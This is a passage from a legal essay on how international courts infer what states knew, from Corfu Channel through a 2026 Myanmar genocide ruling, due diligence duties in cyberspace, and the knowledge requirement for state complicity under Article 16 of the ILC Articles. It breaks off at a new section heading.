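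The Court also had a chance in that case to draw an adverse inference against Britain, which had refused to produce its naval orders. The Court's Statute allows it to call for documents, but if a party refuses, the Statute provides only that the Court takes formal note. The judges drew no inference from Britain's refusal, but they did not say they could never draw one.

The duty to explain, which the Court placed on a state in control of the territory, was just as limited, because the Court attached no penalty to it. A state that gives no explanation does not automatically lose, but it leaves the claimant's inferences unanswered. The Court came closest to a penalty when it treated Albania's failure to investigate as a sign of knowledge. Even that was not an adverse inference from withheld evidence, because Albania had held no inquiry and so had no report to withhold.

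In his 1949 note *Corfu Channel Case*, the American scholar Quincy Wright considered a simpler explanation of the result, that the law presumes a state knows what happens in its territory. Albania would then have had to prove that it was not negligent. But he recognised that the Court had drawn a "more subtle distinction". The difference mattered in a later case about arms smuggling, which might well have been decided the other way under such a presumption.

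### Smugglers and rebels

In the early 1980s, the United States armed the contras, rebels who were fighting Nicaragua's Sandinista government. When Nicaragua sued, the United States argued that it was defending El Salvador against rebels whom Nicaragua was arming. This made Nicaragua the accused state on that point, although it had brought the case, *Nicaragua v. United States*. The United States withdrew before the ICJ (1986) considered the accusation, so no American lawyer argued it.

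The Court had no full proof that arms had reached the Salvadoran rebels through Nicaragua before the early months of 1981, but it inferred this from several indications that pointed the same way, many of which Nicaragua itself had supplied. According to a newspaper report, Nicaragua's leader, Daniel Ortega, had said that his government took measures at about that time to stop people using an airstrip for such activities. The Court treated the promptness of the closure as a strong sign that smugglers had been using the strip. This reasoning is slightly uncomfortable, because a government that acts on a warning supplies evidence against itself. But the Court used the closure only to show that there had been some traffic, not that the government was behind it.

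The evidence of arms traffic after early 1981 was very weak, and the judges held this against the accuser. The United States was monitoring air, sea and land traffic in the region with extensive equipment, yet neither it nor El Salvador had managed to trace and intercept the arms. The Court reasoned that either the traffic was smaller than they alleged, or it was moving without the knowledge of governments that wanted to stop it, in which case it could also have escaped Nicaragua's notice. The Court then quoted its 1949 statement about control of territory and found insufficient evidence that Nicaragua's government was responsible for any arms traffic, either before or after early 1981.

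This is consistent with the Corfu Channel case, although the missing evidence had the opposite effect. A gap in the evidence is much easier to excuse when the accuser had no means of looking than when it had the best surveillance in the region. The inference from what the United States failed to detect to what Nicaragua knew is weaker. The Americans were trying to detect somebody else's smuggling, whereas a government that organises smuggling already knows about it. Their failure to find the arms shows only that Nicaragua's government could have been ignorant. Because the burden of proof had not shifted to Nicaragua, that possibility was enough for its defence. Judge Schwebel, the American member of the Court, argued in a long dissent that the evidence did implicate the Nicaraguan government.

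Nicaragua's claim of ignorance was also more believable than Albania's. Albania was guarding a narrow strait, and the minelayers had to stay in it for two hours. The arms, if they existed, were moving secretly through a much larger area where El Salvador itself acknowledged there were "traditional smugglers". The Court thought a government could easily fail to notice a limited traffic of this kind.

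Some of the secret evidence in this case belonged to the accuser. In 1981, the United States again raised the arms traffic with Nicaragua, but this time it refused to give details that would have helped to stop the traffic, saying that disclosure would endanger its sources. The Court said it could not judge evidence it had not seen, and gave it no weight. It added, "in passing", that if the evidence existed, the United States could have been expected to use it to disrupt the traffic, for instance by arranging strong patrols along the borders of El Salvador and Honduras. This comes close to an adverse inference, though not a very strong one, because a government may know that arms are arriving without knowing where to put the patrols. Still, the Court's response shows that a state relying on intelligence can also lose by keeping its evidence secret.

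Nicaragua's failure to answer a different accusation did count against it. The United States had filed a Honduran document listing 35 border incidents in 1982, along with diplomatic protests from Honduras and Costa Rica. Nicaragua's agent promised to deal with the alleged attacks at the merits stage, but its foreign minister's declaration rejected the claims about arms and did not mention the incidents. The ICJ admitted that it had less information than it would have liked, but still considered it established that Nicaragua was responsible for certain incursions into both countries. The burden of proof had not formally shifted, but Nicaragua had given no specific reply to specific, documented accusations.

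In *Armed Activities on the Territory of the Congo* (2005), the Court had to decide whether a government's inaction showed that it tolerated rebels on its territory. The Democratic Republic of the Congo had sued Uganda for invading it, and Uganda counterclaimed that Congo, then called Zaire, had tolerated rebels who attacked Uganda from Congolese territory. Knowledge was not in dispute, because Congo accepted that the rebels had operated there since at least 1986, but Uganda also had to prove tolerance. For the years before President Mobutu fell in May 1997, the Court refused to infer it from Zaire's inaction. The rebels operated in the remote Rwenzori mountains, where the central government had almost no presence, and the Court thought that neither country could have stopped all their activities.

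Inaction is good evidence of a choice only if the government could have acted. Albania could at least have protested about the mines and held an inquiry. It is less clear what Zaire could have done in the Rwenzori. Judge Kooijmans objected, in a separate opinion, that a state with a duty to be vigilant should have to show what efforts it made and what difficulties it met. This is a reasonable demand, since Zaire was much better placed than Uganda to say what orders it had given. But his approach would have moved part of the burden of proof to Congo, which the majority did not do.

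### The blacked-out minutes

In its case against Serbia, Bosnia gave the Court a better reason to draw an adverse inference. During the war, the presidents of Yugoslavia, Serbia and Montenegro sat on the Supreme Defence Council, which kept records of its meetings. Serbia had given these records to the international criminal tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, which tried individuals, but the public versions had passages blacked out. Bosnia asked the International Court of Justice to call for the full text. Serbia objected that the passages were military secrets and affected its national security. Bosnia argued that Serbia's refusal to produce the full text should shift the burden of proof to Serbia, especially on whether the crimes were attributable to it.

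In its 2007 judgment, the Court did not call for the documents or reverse the burden of proof. It pointed out that Bosnia already had extensive evidence, especially from the tribunal's records, and had made ample use of it. It also noted Bosnia's suggestion that the Court might draw its own conclusions from the refusal, but did not say what conclusions, if any, it had drawn.

The Court's vice-president, Judge Al-Khasawneh, criticised this in his dissent. He thought the Court should have asked for the full documents, because they could reasonably be expected to shed light on intent and attribution, the central questions in the case. The Court only noted Bosnia's suggestion, and he thought it should have given it some effect, either by shifting the burden of proof or by allowing the more liberal use of inference that it had allowed Britain in 1949.

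His criticism is persuasive. A claimant can have thousands of documents about a massacre and still lack the few that record what leaders in another capital knew of it. The Court went on to find no proof that the authorities in Belgrade had been clearly aware of the genocide, and records of their own meetings are an obvious place to look for such proof. Serbia's refusal would not have been enough to prove that they knew, because an innocent government can also have military secrets, and the missing passages might have concerned pay or supplies. But the Court could have called for the full text and then decided how much weight to give a refusal. It never did, so it had no formal refusal to take note of.

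### When the burden moves

Three years later, the Court accepted that the burden of proof does not always fall on the claimant. Ahmadou Sadio Diallo, a Guinean businessman, had lived in Congo for 32 years when the authorities arrested him in November 1995 and expelled him the following January. Guinea sued on his behalf, complaining among other things that nobody had told him he could ask his consulate for help. To prove this, Guinea would have had to show that a conversation in Congolese custody never took place.

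In its 2010 *Diallo* judgment, the Court held that a claimant normally does not have to prove that a public authority failed to follow a required procedure, because an authority that did follow it can generally show this from its own papers. Congo said late in the proceedings that its officials had told Diallo orally about consular help, but it offered no evidence, and the Court found it in breach. Guinea also alleged that Diallo had received death threats in detention, but this allegation failed because Guinea produced no evidence of them. A state does not automatically lose when it cannot find a document. The Court noted that some duties normally produce paperwork and others do not, and that it must take account of how much time has passed.

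The reasoning in *Diallo*, which spared Guinea from having to prove a negative, is hard to apply to a state's knowledge. When a state says that it did not know something, shifting the burden of proof would require that state to prove a negative. Albania could have produced its lookouts' logs, but an empty log could equally mean that a sentry saw nothing or that he saw the ships and told his commander in person.

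The European Court of Human Rights shifts the burden of proof more readily when somebody has been in the state's custody. Khaled El-Masri, a German citizen, said Macedonian officers stopped him at the border on 31 December 2003, held him in a Skopje hotel for 23 days and handed him to the CIA, which flew him to Afghanistan. The government said it had only questioned him about his passport, and that he had stayed at the hotel by choice before leaving for Kosovo.

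In *El-Masri v. the former Yugoslav Republic of Macedonia* (2012), the European court first asked whether there was prima facie evidence for El-Masri's account, meaning enough to support it if unanswered. It found flight records that matched his account, hair tests that were consistent with it, and a statement by the interior minister at the time confirming that officers had held him and handed him to the Americans. The court then shifted the burden to the government under its established rule that authorities may have to explain events within their exclusive knowledge, as with people in custody. The government gave no satisfactory explanation, so the court drew inferences against it and held El-Masri's account proved beyond reasonable doubt.

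The European court therefore combined all these devices without lowering the standard of proof. It can do this partly because its rules require states to give it all the facilities it needs for an investigation, and allow it to draw inferences when a state fails to produce what it asks for. Another reason is that a state that locks somebody up controls almost everything that happens to him and ought to keep a record of it. No government has that much control over a coastline or a mountain range. Even if the International Court of Justice had adopted the European approach to custody, Nicaragua would not have had to prove that it knew nothing about the smugglers.

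### The evidence against Myanmar

The Gambia had to prove what happened in Rakhine State, in Myanmar, which United Nations investigators could not enter. At the hearings in January 2026, its lawyers also accused Myanmar of destroying evidence to hide the scale of the killing (The Standard, *Gambia accuses Myanmar of hiding genocide evidence*, 2026). On 19 November, the International Court of Justice nevertheless held Myanmar responsible for committing genocide. The court had never before held a state directly responsible for genocide (Becker and Trapp, *The Court Has Now Opened the Door*, 2026).

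The Court reached this result without relaxing its standard of proof. According to Milanovic's *Did the Court Change its Approach to Defining or Proving Genocidal Intent* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), paragraph 80 reaffirmed that genocide requires "fully conclusive" evidence and that the necessary level of certainty depends on the seriousness of the allegation, although Judge Charlesworth had invited the Court to take a different approach. He considers the standard practically the same as proof beyond reasonable doubt, a phrase the Court had avoided in earlier genocide cases because of its association with criminal trials. Some months before the judgment, *From Fact-Finding to Fact-Proving at the ICJ* (Opinio Juris, 2026) had argued that the Court's rules of evidence were designed to make findings of genocide rare. In this case, those rules still led the Court to reject one of the four kinds of genocidal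 act that The Gambia alleged, measures intended to prevent births, because The Gambia had not conclusively proved it.

The Court dealt with Myanmar's non-co-operation in paragraphs 128 to 131, at the end of its discussion of how much weight the evidence deserved and separately from its paragraph on the burden of proof. This placement suggests that the Court treated non-co-operation as affecting the value of the evidence it had, much as it had treated territorial control in 1949, and not as a reason to make Myanmar prove its innocence. It cannot show whether the Court also drew an adverse inference.

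Myanmar argued that it did not have to prove an innocent explanation for its conduct. Just Security, writing before the judgment, criticised Myanmar's argument but agreed that the state had no such legal burden. A state in that position still takes a risk if it offers no explanation, or a poor one. Myanmar said its forces had been fighting an armed group, and the judges compared this explanation with what the forces had done. According to *The Rohingya genocide ruling, explained*, the judges found many features of the operations "inconsistent" with an intent to carry out counter-insurgency.

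The Gambia could also use evidence that independent investigators had collected without Myanmar's help. A United Nations fact-finding mission had required only reasonable grounds to believe that an event had happened. The Court used the mission's reports with some caution because of this lower standard, but considered its methods rigorous. It gave considerable weight to reports by another United Nations body, the Independent Investigative Mechanism for Myanmar, which had collected evidence with proof beyond reasonable doubt in mind. The Mechanism's own account, IIMM (2026), records that it shared material with both governments and that both relied on it extensively. Britain had no such body in 1946 and had to rely on its own minesweepers.

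To infer genocidal intent from a pattern of conduct, the Court asks whether that intent is the only reasonable inference. This test is close to the 1949 requirement that an inference leave no room for reasonable doubt, because any reasonable explanation incompatible with the claimant's allegation leaves room for doubt. The newer wording mainly directs judges to consider the alternatives one by one.

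An alternative explanation for a state's conduct does not always defeat a claim of genocide. Klamberg (2026), in *The Only Reasonable Inference*, points out that a state may have intended genocide as well as forced displacement or collective punishment. According to Klamberg, the judges in the Myanmar case agreed that genocidal intent need not be the only intent, but disagreed about which inferences the evidence allowed.

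## When it is enough that a state should have known

Bosnia could not prove that the authorities in Belgrade had been clearly aware of the genocide at Srebrenica, but it still won on the duty to prevent genocide, because that duty also covered a risk they should have noticed. A rule of this kind can help a claimant more than any method of proving what a foreign official knew. But governments disagree about how far constructive knowledge, meaning what a state should have known, applies beyond genocide and a few other subjects. Much of the disagreement is about the word "knowingly" in the Corfu Channel judgment.

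### Two readings of "allow knowingly"

In 1949, the International Court of Justice said that every state has an obligation not to "allow knowingly" the use of its territory to violate other states' rights. Suppose criminals rent servers in some country and use them to shut down hospitals abroad. A security company publishes the servers' addresses, but nobody in the host government reads its reports. The government has probably breached its obligation if that obligation covers what a diligent government would have found out, but it has not if the obligation requires actual knowledge.

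The first argument for requiring actual knowledge is that the word "knowingly" would be redundant if ignorance were no defence. The rest of the judgment in *Corfu Channel Case* fits this reading. The Court derived Albania's duties from its knowledge of the minelaying. The majority also found that Albania had known, although it could have avoided its hardest question by holding, as Azevedo did, that Albania had been negligent in placing its lookouts.

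The wider reading relies on the Court's statement that control of territory alone does not show that a state "knew, or ought to have known" of an unlawful act. The Court would have had little reason to mention what a state ought to have known if only actual knowledge could matter. It added that control has no such effect "by itself and apart from other circumstances", which leaves room for circumstances in which a state is responsible because it ought to have known. It also said that a state may have to explain how it used its means of information and inquiry, which suggests that the state should have used them.

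Each of these hints can be answered. A court can reject an argument without accepting its premise, and the duty to explain concerns what a state tells others after the event. So the reading that requires actual knowledge better explains what the Court decided in 1949. But the Court found that Albania knew, so it did not need to decide whether negligence would have been enough, and its judgment doesn't rule out a wider duty.

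Later writers have tended to widen the 1949 rule. *Due diligence in early practice, the International Law Commission agenda and cyberspace* (2026), from UNIDIR, the United Nations' disarmament research institute, derives two conditions from the case: the state must know of a *potential* harm to another state, and must have a real possibility of preventing or reducing that harm through reasonable action. In the case itself, the mines were already in Albanian waters, and the Court asked whether Albania knew they were there. Knowledge of a potential harm is a looser requirement, and it brings the rule closer to the rules on prevention that courts developed later.

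### How much a state must know before it has to act

Those courts have required different amounts of knowledge for different duties, ranging roughly from a government that has received a call for help down to one that could merely have foreseen some harm. A state that breaches a duty requiring less knowledge is responsible for its own carelessness, which is a less serious charge than taking part in what somebody else did.

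**Direct notice.** On 4 November 1979, several hundred militants overran the United States embassy in Tehran. During the attack, which lasted about three hours, the staff repeatedly called the Iranian authorities for help, and the head of the mission, who was at the foreign ministry, asked for it in person, but nobody came. In its 1980 judgment in the Tehran Hostages case, the International Court of Justice held Iran responsible for its own inaction, though it did not treat the militants as agents of Iran at that stage. The court found that the authorities were "fully aware" that they needed to act urgently and had the means to do so. They had protected the embassy earlier that year, and they ended a brief occupation of the British embassy within days of the attack.

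The Court did not have to infer what Iran knew, because the victims had notified Iran themselves. The judges described this notice as a fact of the case and did not make it a requirement, though the case is sometimes cited as if they did. The treaty they applied obliges a host state to take all appropriate steps to protect an embassy and does not mention knowledge, so Iran might well have lost even if the victims had been unable to notify it.

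**Suspicion.** A state that has received an allegation knows only that somebody has made it. The Court decided what follows from an allegation in January 2024, in a case Ukraine had brought against Russia under the 1999 convention against the financing of terrorism. Ukraine complained that Russia had done nothing about people raising money for armed groups in eastern Ukraine. The Court set a different threshold for each of the convention's several duties.

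To commit the offence of financing terrorism, a person must provide or collect funds intending that they be used for terrorist acts, or knowing that they will be used that way. The knowledge must be actual, although a court may infer it from circumstances, such as the notoriety of the group receiving the money. One government's decision to call the group terrorist is not enough to establish that knowledge. A state's duty to freeze funds or start a prosecution has a lower threshold, but still requires reasonable grounds for suspicion. The duty to investigate has a lower threshold still, and arises once the state receives information that an alleged offender may be in its territory. The Court called this threshold relatively low because an investigation is meant to establish the facts, but added that a state need not investigate wholly unsubstantiated allegations.

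In 2014, Ukraine sent Russia diplomatic notes that named suspects and described what they had allegedly done. The Court thought the notes contained too little information to oblige Russia to freeze anyone's assets or prosecute anyone, but enough to require an investigation. It held Russia responsible for failing to investigate and rejected Ukraine's other claims under the convention.

The low threshold makes sense because a mistaken investigation does far less harm than a mistaken conviction. It also deals with wilful blindness, since a state that had to investigate only when it already knew of an offence could avoid the duty by never looking. Russia had to check Ukraine's claims even if it did not accept them.

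**Awareness of a serious risk.** Sometimes a state has to act even though nobody has made an allegation. The International Court of Justice's test for preventing genocide covers such cases, and the European Court of Human Rights uses a similar test when police fail to protect somebody's life. *Osman v. the United Kingdom* (1998) concerned a London teacher who became obsessed with a pupil, shot and wounded him, and killed his father. The European court asked whether the police knew, or ought to have known, of a real and immediate risk to the life of an identified person. It rejected the British government's argument that the police should answer only for gross negligence or wilful disregard of their duty.

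The family still lost. The teacher had behaved alarmingly for months, but the court could not identify a point at which the police should have known he was about to kill. Judges who apply a should-have-known test carefully can still find for the state, because the test does not make every harm foreseeable in hindsight.

**Foreseeable harm.** Environmental law goes furthest, because it requires states to look for risks that nobody has noticed yet. In the Pulp Mills case, Argentina complained that Uruguay had authorised two mills on the river between them. In its 2010 judgment, the International Court of Justice traced the duty to prevent cross-border environmental damage to due diligence and quoted its own phrase from 1949, including the word "knowingly". It concluded that a state must use "all the means at its disposal" to avoid activities in its territory that significantly damage another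 state's environment. It also held that general international law requires an environmental impact assessment before an industrial project that may cause significant harm across a border.

A government that licenses a mill without the required assessment cannot plead that it didn't know the mill would pollute, because it was obliged to find out. The International Law Commission had taken a similar view in its 2001 articles on preventing transboundary harm, which are separate from the ILC Articles on State Responsibility. Its commentary on them treats risk objectively, as what a properly informed observer saw or ought to have seen, so a risk counts even if the government failed to notice it.

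Even with a foreseeability standard, Argentina won only part of its case. The Court found that Uruguay had breached its procedural duties by authorising the mills before properly informing the joint river commission. It did not find that Uruguay had failed to prevent pollution, because Argentina had not proved it. The Court also rejected Argentina's argument that a precautionary approach should shift the burden of proof to Uruguay. A lower threshold of knowledge changes what a claimant has to prove, but the claimant still bears the burden of proof.

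On 23 July 2025, the Court extended this reasoning to greenhouse gases in a unanimous advisory opinion on climate change. Such an opinion does not bind states, but it is an authoritative account of the law. The Court held that the customary duty to prevent significant environmental harm covers the climate and requires a stringent standard of due diligence. How much each state must do depends partly on its capabilities and on the available science, which states must seek out. The Court relied heavily on the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations' scientific body on the subject.

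Governments approve the summaries of those reports line by line, so a state that claimed today not to know of the general danger would contradict a text its own officials had accepted. For present emissions, it therefore hardly matters whether the rule requires actual or constructive knowledge. It could matter a great deal for emissions from decades ago, for which a claimant might have to show what a government had read, or should have read, at the time.

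Due diligence also requires a government to supervise private companies. Institut de Droit International (2025), a resolution by an association of international lawyers, calls for suitable rules and "an adequate level of vigilance in their enforcement", for public and private operators alike. It concerns the environment beyond any state's borders, such as the high seas. Under the resolution, the standard varies with factors including the probability and degree of the risk, scientific knowledge, and the technologies available. A government that did enough ten years ago may therefore be careless if it does the same today.

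### Cyber operations

Unlike a minefield or a power station, a cyberattack can pass through computers in a dozen countries within seconds, and private companies run most of the networks it uses. The victim can often trace the attack to a country without being able to show that its government was involved. Japan and Norway have pointed out that due diligence is useful here, because the victim can complain that the government failed to stop the attack, whoever launched it. How useful it is depends on what the government must have known for that complaint to succeed.

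In 2015, a United Nations group of government experts agreed on a voluntary norm that states "should not knowingly allow" others to use their territory for internationally wrongful acts involving information and communications technologies. In 2021, as UNIDIR recounts, a second group expected a state to respond if it was aware of such an act or had "been notified in good faith". The group also said that the norm does not oblige states to monitor all such activity in their territory. The experts did not mention what a state should have known.

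A larger working group, open to all the organisation's members, then discussed the subject from 2021 to 2025 and made little progress. According to *International law* (Gronke and Steinbrecher, 2026), many states stressed that they should not knowingly allow others to use their territory for harm, but states could not agree on exactly what due diligence requires, or even on whether it is legally binding. The group's final report does little more than list due diligence among the topics states had discussed.

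Independent experts went further in the Tallinn Manual 2.0 (2017), which treats due diligence as binding and accepts constructive knowledge. An international group of lawyers drew up this set of rules at the invitation of a NATO-accredited research centre in Estonia. They disagreed about whether a state must prevent attacks or only react to them, according to the Observer Research Foundation's *The responsibility to inspect*.

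The Cyber Law Toolkit is an online reference work that collects national positions, and its *Due diligence* page follows the Manual closely. On this account, a state is in breach only if somebody has used its territory, or infrastructure under its control, for an act contrary to the victim's rights. The act must also have serious adverse consequences and be one that would have been unlawful if the state had done it itself. Finally, the state must have had actual or constructive knowledge of the act and failed to take all feasible measures against it. A state that should have known about an act is therefore not in breach if the act's consequences were minor.

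States have moved towards the Manual, though not all of them. According to a talk on the Council of Europe's website, 35 states and two international organisations have published views on how international law applies in cyberspace. The table shows some of what they have written about due diligence.

| Position | Is due diligence binding in cyberspace? | Is it enough that the state should have known? |
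|---|---|---|
| Netherlands (2019) | Yes | Yes |
| Norway (2021) | Yes | Yes |
| Switzerland (2021) | Yes | Yes |
| Sweden (2022) | Yes | Yes, in principle |
| Ireland (2023) | Yes | It can be, but states have no shared view of when |
| African Union (2024) | Yes | Yes, subject to capacity |
| Austria (2024) | Yes | Yes |
| Canada (2022) | Undecided | Refers only to knowledge |
| Israel (2020) | No | Does not address it |
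| United Kingdom (2021) | No | Does not address it |
| United States (2021) | Not shown to be a general obligation | Refers to notified states |
| New Zealand (2025) | Not yet convinced | No |

Costa Rica, the Czech Republic and Romania also accept constructive knowledge. The African Union speaks for 55 member states, so on paper a large part of the world has accepted it. However, the African Union's position is not entirely consistent. One paragraph covers an act that a state "knows or should have known" about, while the next says that the duty arises "only if a State has knowledge", then returns to what a state "has reason to know". The most natural explanation is that the drafters counted constructive knowledge as a kind of knowledge, just as the Tallinn lawyers read "knowingly" to include it.

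New Zealand is the clearest opponent of the "should have known" standard. In *The Application of International Law to State Activity in Cyberspace*, updated in June 2025, its Ministry of Foreign Affairs and Trade doubts that states have a binding duty of due diligence for cyber operations, and says any such duty should apply only to states with "actual, rather than constructive, knowledge". Israel, the United Kingdom and the United States object to the duty itself, because they do not think enough states have treated due diligence as law for it to have become a customary rule.

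In practice, the two camps disagree mainly about governments that nobody has notified, because many of the sceptics still expect a state to act once it has been told about an attack. New Zealand expects an appropriate response to a credible notification. The United States has found no general obligation, but believes that a state that receives notice "must take reasonable steps". In Austria's example of a breach, criminals operating from one country encrypt the files of another country's foreign ministry. The victim traces the criminals and notifies the first country's government, which refuses to investigate. The United States would probably condemn the refusal too, though not as a breach of a general legal duty.

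The International Law Commission may eventually settle some of this. In 2025, it added due diligence to its programme and appointed its member Penelope Ridings, a New Zealand lawyer, as special rapporteur on the topic. Her first report, from 2026, surveys the history of due diligence since the late nineteenth century and sets out questions for later. The Commission has adopted no text on the topic, which is listed as work in progress in *Due diligence in international law*, a United Nations guide to the Commission's work. According to Ridings's website, the General Assembly's legal committee starts debating the report on 26 October 2026, and governments have been asked for examples of their practice.

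Ridings and her colleagues first have to decide what due diligence is. In a lecture, Ridings asked whether the International Court of Justice had made possible a general obligation not to harm other states' rights and interests, or had kept due diligence as a standard attached to particular obligations. If it is only a standard, each obligation could set its own threshold, so there may be no single answer to whether constructive knowledge is enough. The cases from Tehran to the climate opinion seem to fit this second view better.

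In *Statement on the First Report on Due Diligence in International Law*, Oyarzábal (2026), who sits on the Commission with Ridings, called for "a more robust analysis of the 'ought to have known' standard". He argued that due diligence has historically depended on the vigilance of a good government as well as on actual notice, and that states should know more as technology improves. But he warned the Commission against treating environmental law, where courts have developed due diligence most fully, as a template for every other field.

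### Would states have to monitor everything?

Israel based its objection on a similar warning. It argued that a government usually controls or at least oversees a polluting power plant, whereas cyberspace is mostly private and decentralised. If a state is responsible for attacks it should have noticed, the safe course is to watch all traffic on its networks. That would be expensive for any government and impossible for many, and the rule would give the others an excuse for mass surveillance.

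Austria, Costa Rica, the Czech Republic, Ireland and Norway accept constructive knowledge but deny that due diligence requires general monitoring. Austria adds that no government may use the duty of due diligence as an excuse to infringe human rights. Accepting constructive knowledge without requiring general monitoring may be inconsistent, because it seems odd to blame a government for missing something it had no duty to look for.

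Norway gives the best answer, which is that a state should have known what it would have become aware of "in the normal course of events". An attack that uses publicly known and easily detected malware is more likely to meet this test than one that uses sophisticated malware nobody has seen before. In the hospital example, the host government should have known about the servers because a security company had published their addresses, and reading such reports is an ordinary part of protecting a country's networks. If the criminals had used new software and left the servers after ten minutes, the government would have had no reason to look, so it would not have had constructive knowledge of the attack.

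This duty requires a government to set up the ordinary means of hearing about attacks and to follow up what it hears, which is much less than watching everything. The European court similarly said in *Osman* that the duty to protect life must not place an impossible or disproportionate burden on the police. The objection is much stronger against a rule that presumes a state knows whatever happens in its territory, a presumption the International Court of Justice rejected in 1949. Austria and the African Union also reject it in their positions.

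The other common reply is that the duty varies with capacity. Switzerland, the Czech Republic and Italy all say that a court should take a state's resources into account, and Estonia includes the state's technical, political and legal capacities. *Due diligence in international law* (Besson 2023) treats capacity as one of six factors that make the duty vary, along with knowledge of the harm or risk, control over its source, its likelihood, its severity, and the vulnerability of those it threatens. On that view, what a state knows affects how much it must do, as well as whether it must act at all. A government with a vague warning has to do something, such as make inquiries, and a government with the attackers' names and addresses has to do more.

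Adjusting the duty to a state's capacity answers the complaint about cost, but it gives states a reason not to build that capacity. Canada says that a state with limited technical capabilities would probably not have to respond to an attack that it failed to detect. If that were the whole rule, a government could limit its duties by never training anyone to detect attacks, which would be an institutional form of wilful blindness, while a neighbour that built a good cyber agency would become responsible for much more.

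Austria avoids this by requiring every state to have a minimum of technical infrastructure and capacity. Costa Rica likewise expects basic protective measures, such as a cybercrime law, an emergency response team, and a contact point for other governments. The Commission had already said in its 2001 commentary on transboundary harm that any government should show a minimum of vigilance. Under such a minimum standard, poverty can excuse a state for missing a sophisticated attack, but not for lacking a contact point. Some governments would struggle to meet even this standard without help, which is why the African Union stresses training and information sharing.

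A duty that grows with capacity falls hardest on the states with the most powerful intelligence services. This may be one reason the United States and the United Kingdom are reluctant to accept it, although neither gives this reason. A large surveillance agency could in principle have noticed a great deal that no official ever looked at, so the test should be what a government would have learned by using its powers lawfully and reasonably, not what its equipment could have recorded.

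This is hard to prove, because the accused government knows far more about its own capacity than the victim does. The victim can partly make up for that with outside evidence, for example by showing that a security company had published a report or that other countries' response teams had caught the same malware. Constructive knowledge is therefore easier to prove in such cases than actual knowledge, which would require showing that an official had read the report.

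A victim can also avoid the problem by notifying the government concerned, which then either knows of the attack or has good reason to investigate. But this works only if the victim has traced the attack in time and is willing to reveal how. In the Nicaragua case, the United States withheld details of the alleged arms traffic to protect its sources. A government that has traced hackers through a secret operation may have the same reason to stay silent.

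## What a state must know to be responsible for helping another

If a government gives another government weapons or money for an unlawful attack, the victim can accuse it of taking part in the attack, not just of failing to prevent harm. The general rule for such cases, Article 16 of the ILC Articles, makes a state responsible for aiding or assisting another state's internationally wrongful act if it does so "with knowledge of the circumstances" of that act, and if the act would also have been wrongful if the helper had committed it. In 2007, the International Court of Justice accepted this rule as customary law, which binds states without a treaty.

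Most of the rule is fairly settled, but lawyers disagree about how much the helping state must have known, and whether it must also have wanted the wrongful act to happen. They disagree largely because the Commission put one requirement in the article and a stricter one in its commentary.

### Aid, a link and a shared obligation

Almost any practical help can count as aid. *Aiding and Assisting* (Moynihan 2016), a paper for the policy institute Chatham House, mentions weapons, export credit guarantees, airbases, intelligence and satellite phones. Moral support does not count and, on the traditional view, neither does a failure to act. The Commission also left out incitement, unless concrete support accompanies it. *Equivocal Helpers* (Nolte and Aust 2009) quotes the reasoning of Roberto Ago, who designed the basic structure of the ILC Articles, that a sovereign state's decision remains its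 own even if another state suggested it. So a government that only urges its neighbour to expel a minority does not breach Article 16, but it may do so if it also lends lorries for the expulsion.

According to the commentary in the United Nations volume, the aid need not have been essential to the wrongful act, but it must have "contributed significantly" to it. In one of Moynihan's examples, a state makes a significant contribution by letting another state's aircraft refuel at its base on the way to unlawfully attack a target they could not easily have reached otherwise. In another, a state donates ten jeeps for traffic policing, and the recipient uses the jeeps this frees up to abuse a rebel group elsewhere. She doubts that the link between the donation and the abuse is close enough. But if the donor knew that the recipient would divert its resources in this way, she thinks that knowledge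 would itself suggest a link, so the requirements of knowledge and contribution are not entirely separate.

The requirement of a shared obligation protects states from being bound by treaties they have not joined. If two states have a treaty on fishing quotas, a third state that sells one of them larger nets has not broken the treaty, because it never joined. A shared obligation can still come from different treaties. In Milanovic's example, two states have each promised, in different treaties, not to treat people inhumanely, so neither may help the other to do so.

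A state that meets all these conditions is responsible only for its own help. If the other state would clearly have committed the act anyway, the helper does not have to pay compensation for the act itself. If the other state calls off its attack, the helper has not breached Article 16, even if it had hoped for a massacre.

States rarely test these rules in court, partly because the International Court of Justice will not rule on a helper's responsibility if it must first decide whether an absent state that has not consented to its jurisdiction broke the law. The Commission therefore relied mainly on diplomatic protests, which reveal little about the mental element. In 1984, Iran accused Britain of aiding Iraq, including by supplying chemical weapons. Britain replied that it had no such weapons and had supplied none. Two years later, Libya held Britain partly responsible for an American bombing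 raid because some of the aircraft had taken off from British bases. Britain answered that the raid was lawful self-defence. Neither dispute depended on what Britain had known or wanted.

### How purpose left the text and returned in the commentary

Ago first proposed a rule on complicity in 1978. He had in mind cases in which another state had broken the law "without the slightest doubt". The draft article that grew out of his work covered aid only "if it is established that it is rendered for the commission" of a wrongful act.

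Read literally, "rendered for" is a test of purpose. Shells are rendered for an attack on a hospital if the state delivers them so that the buyer can carry it out, but not if the state delivers them for money. Yet one of Ago's own examples seems to fit a less strict test. In 1958, West Germany let American aircraft use its airfields for the intervention in Lebanon. According to Moynihan, a later scholar argued that this counted as unlawful help because Germany must have been practically certain how the aircraft would be used. A government that opens its airfields to an ally usually does so to please the ally, not to break the law. If the example belongs under the rule, "rendered for" cannot have meant purpose alone.

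The Australian lawyer James Crawford, who took over the project in 1997, revised the draft in 1999. The text the Commission adopted in 2001 omits the words "rendered for", refers only to the helper's knowledge, and adds the condition of a shared obligation. During the drafting, the Nordic countries, South Korea and the United States asked what the knowledge requirement meant. The Netherlands proposed extending it to a state that "should have known" the circumstances. Other governments wanted a stricter test, and the Commission did not adopt the Dutch proposal.

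The Commission's commentary on the article brought purpose back, although the drafting history suggests a rule that requires only actual knowledge. Under the commentary, the helper must give its aid "with a view to facilitating" the wrongful act, and the responsible officials must have "intended" to facilitate it. Milanovic finds the commentary's wording inconsistent throughout. He counts three uses of "with a view to facilitating", three references to a helper acting "deliberately", and two to intention. The first paragraph starts with aid given with a view to facilitating the act, then gives the example of a state "knowingly" paying for it.

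The Commission limited the rule because governments hand out aid through many agencies, and it thought a donor should not have to bear the risk that the recipient will divert the money to something unlawful. This is a good argument for requiring knowledge, because an unsuspecting donor would otherwise be responsible for the recipient's deceit. But it gives little support for requiring purpose as well, since a government that knows its money will pay for an unlawful attack is not running a risk of diversion.

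### Ammunition for an army that shells hospitals

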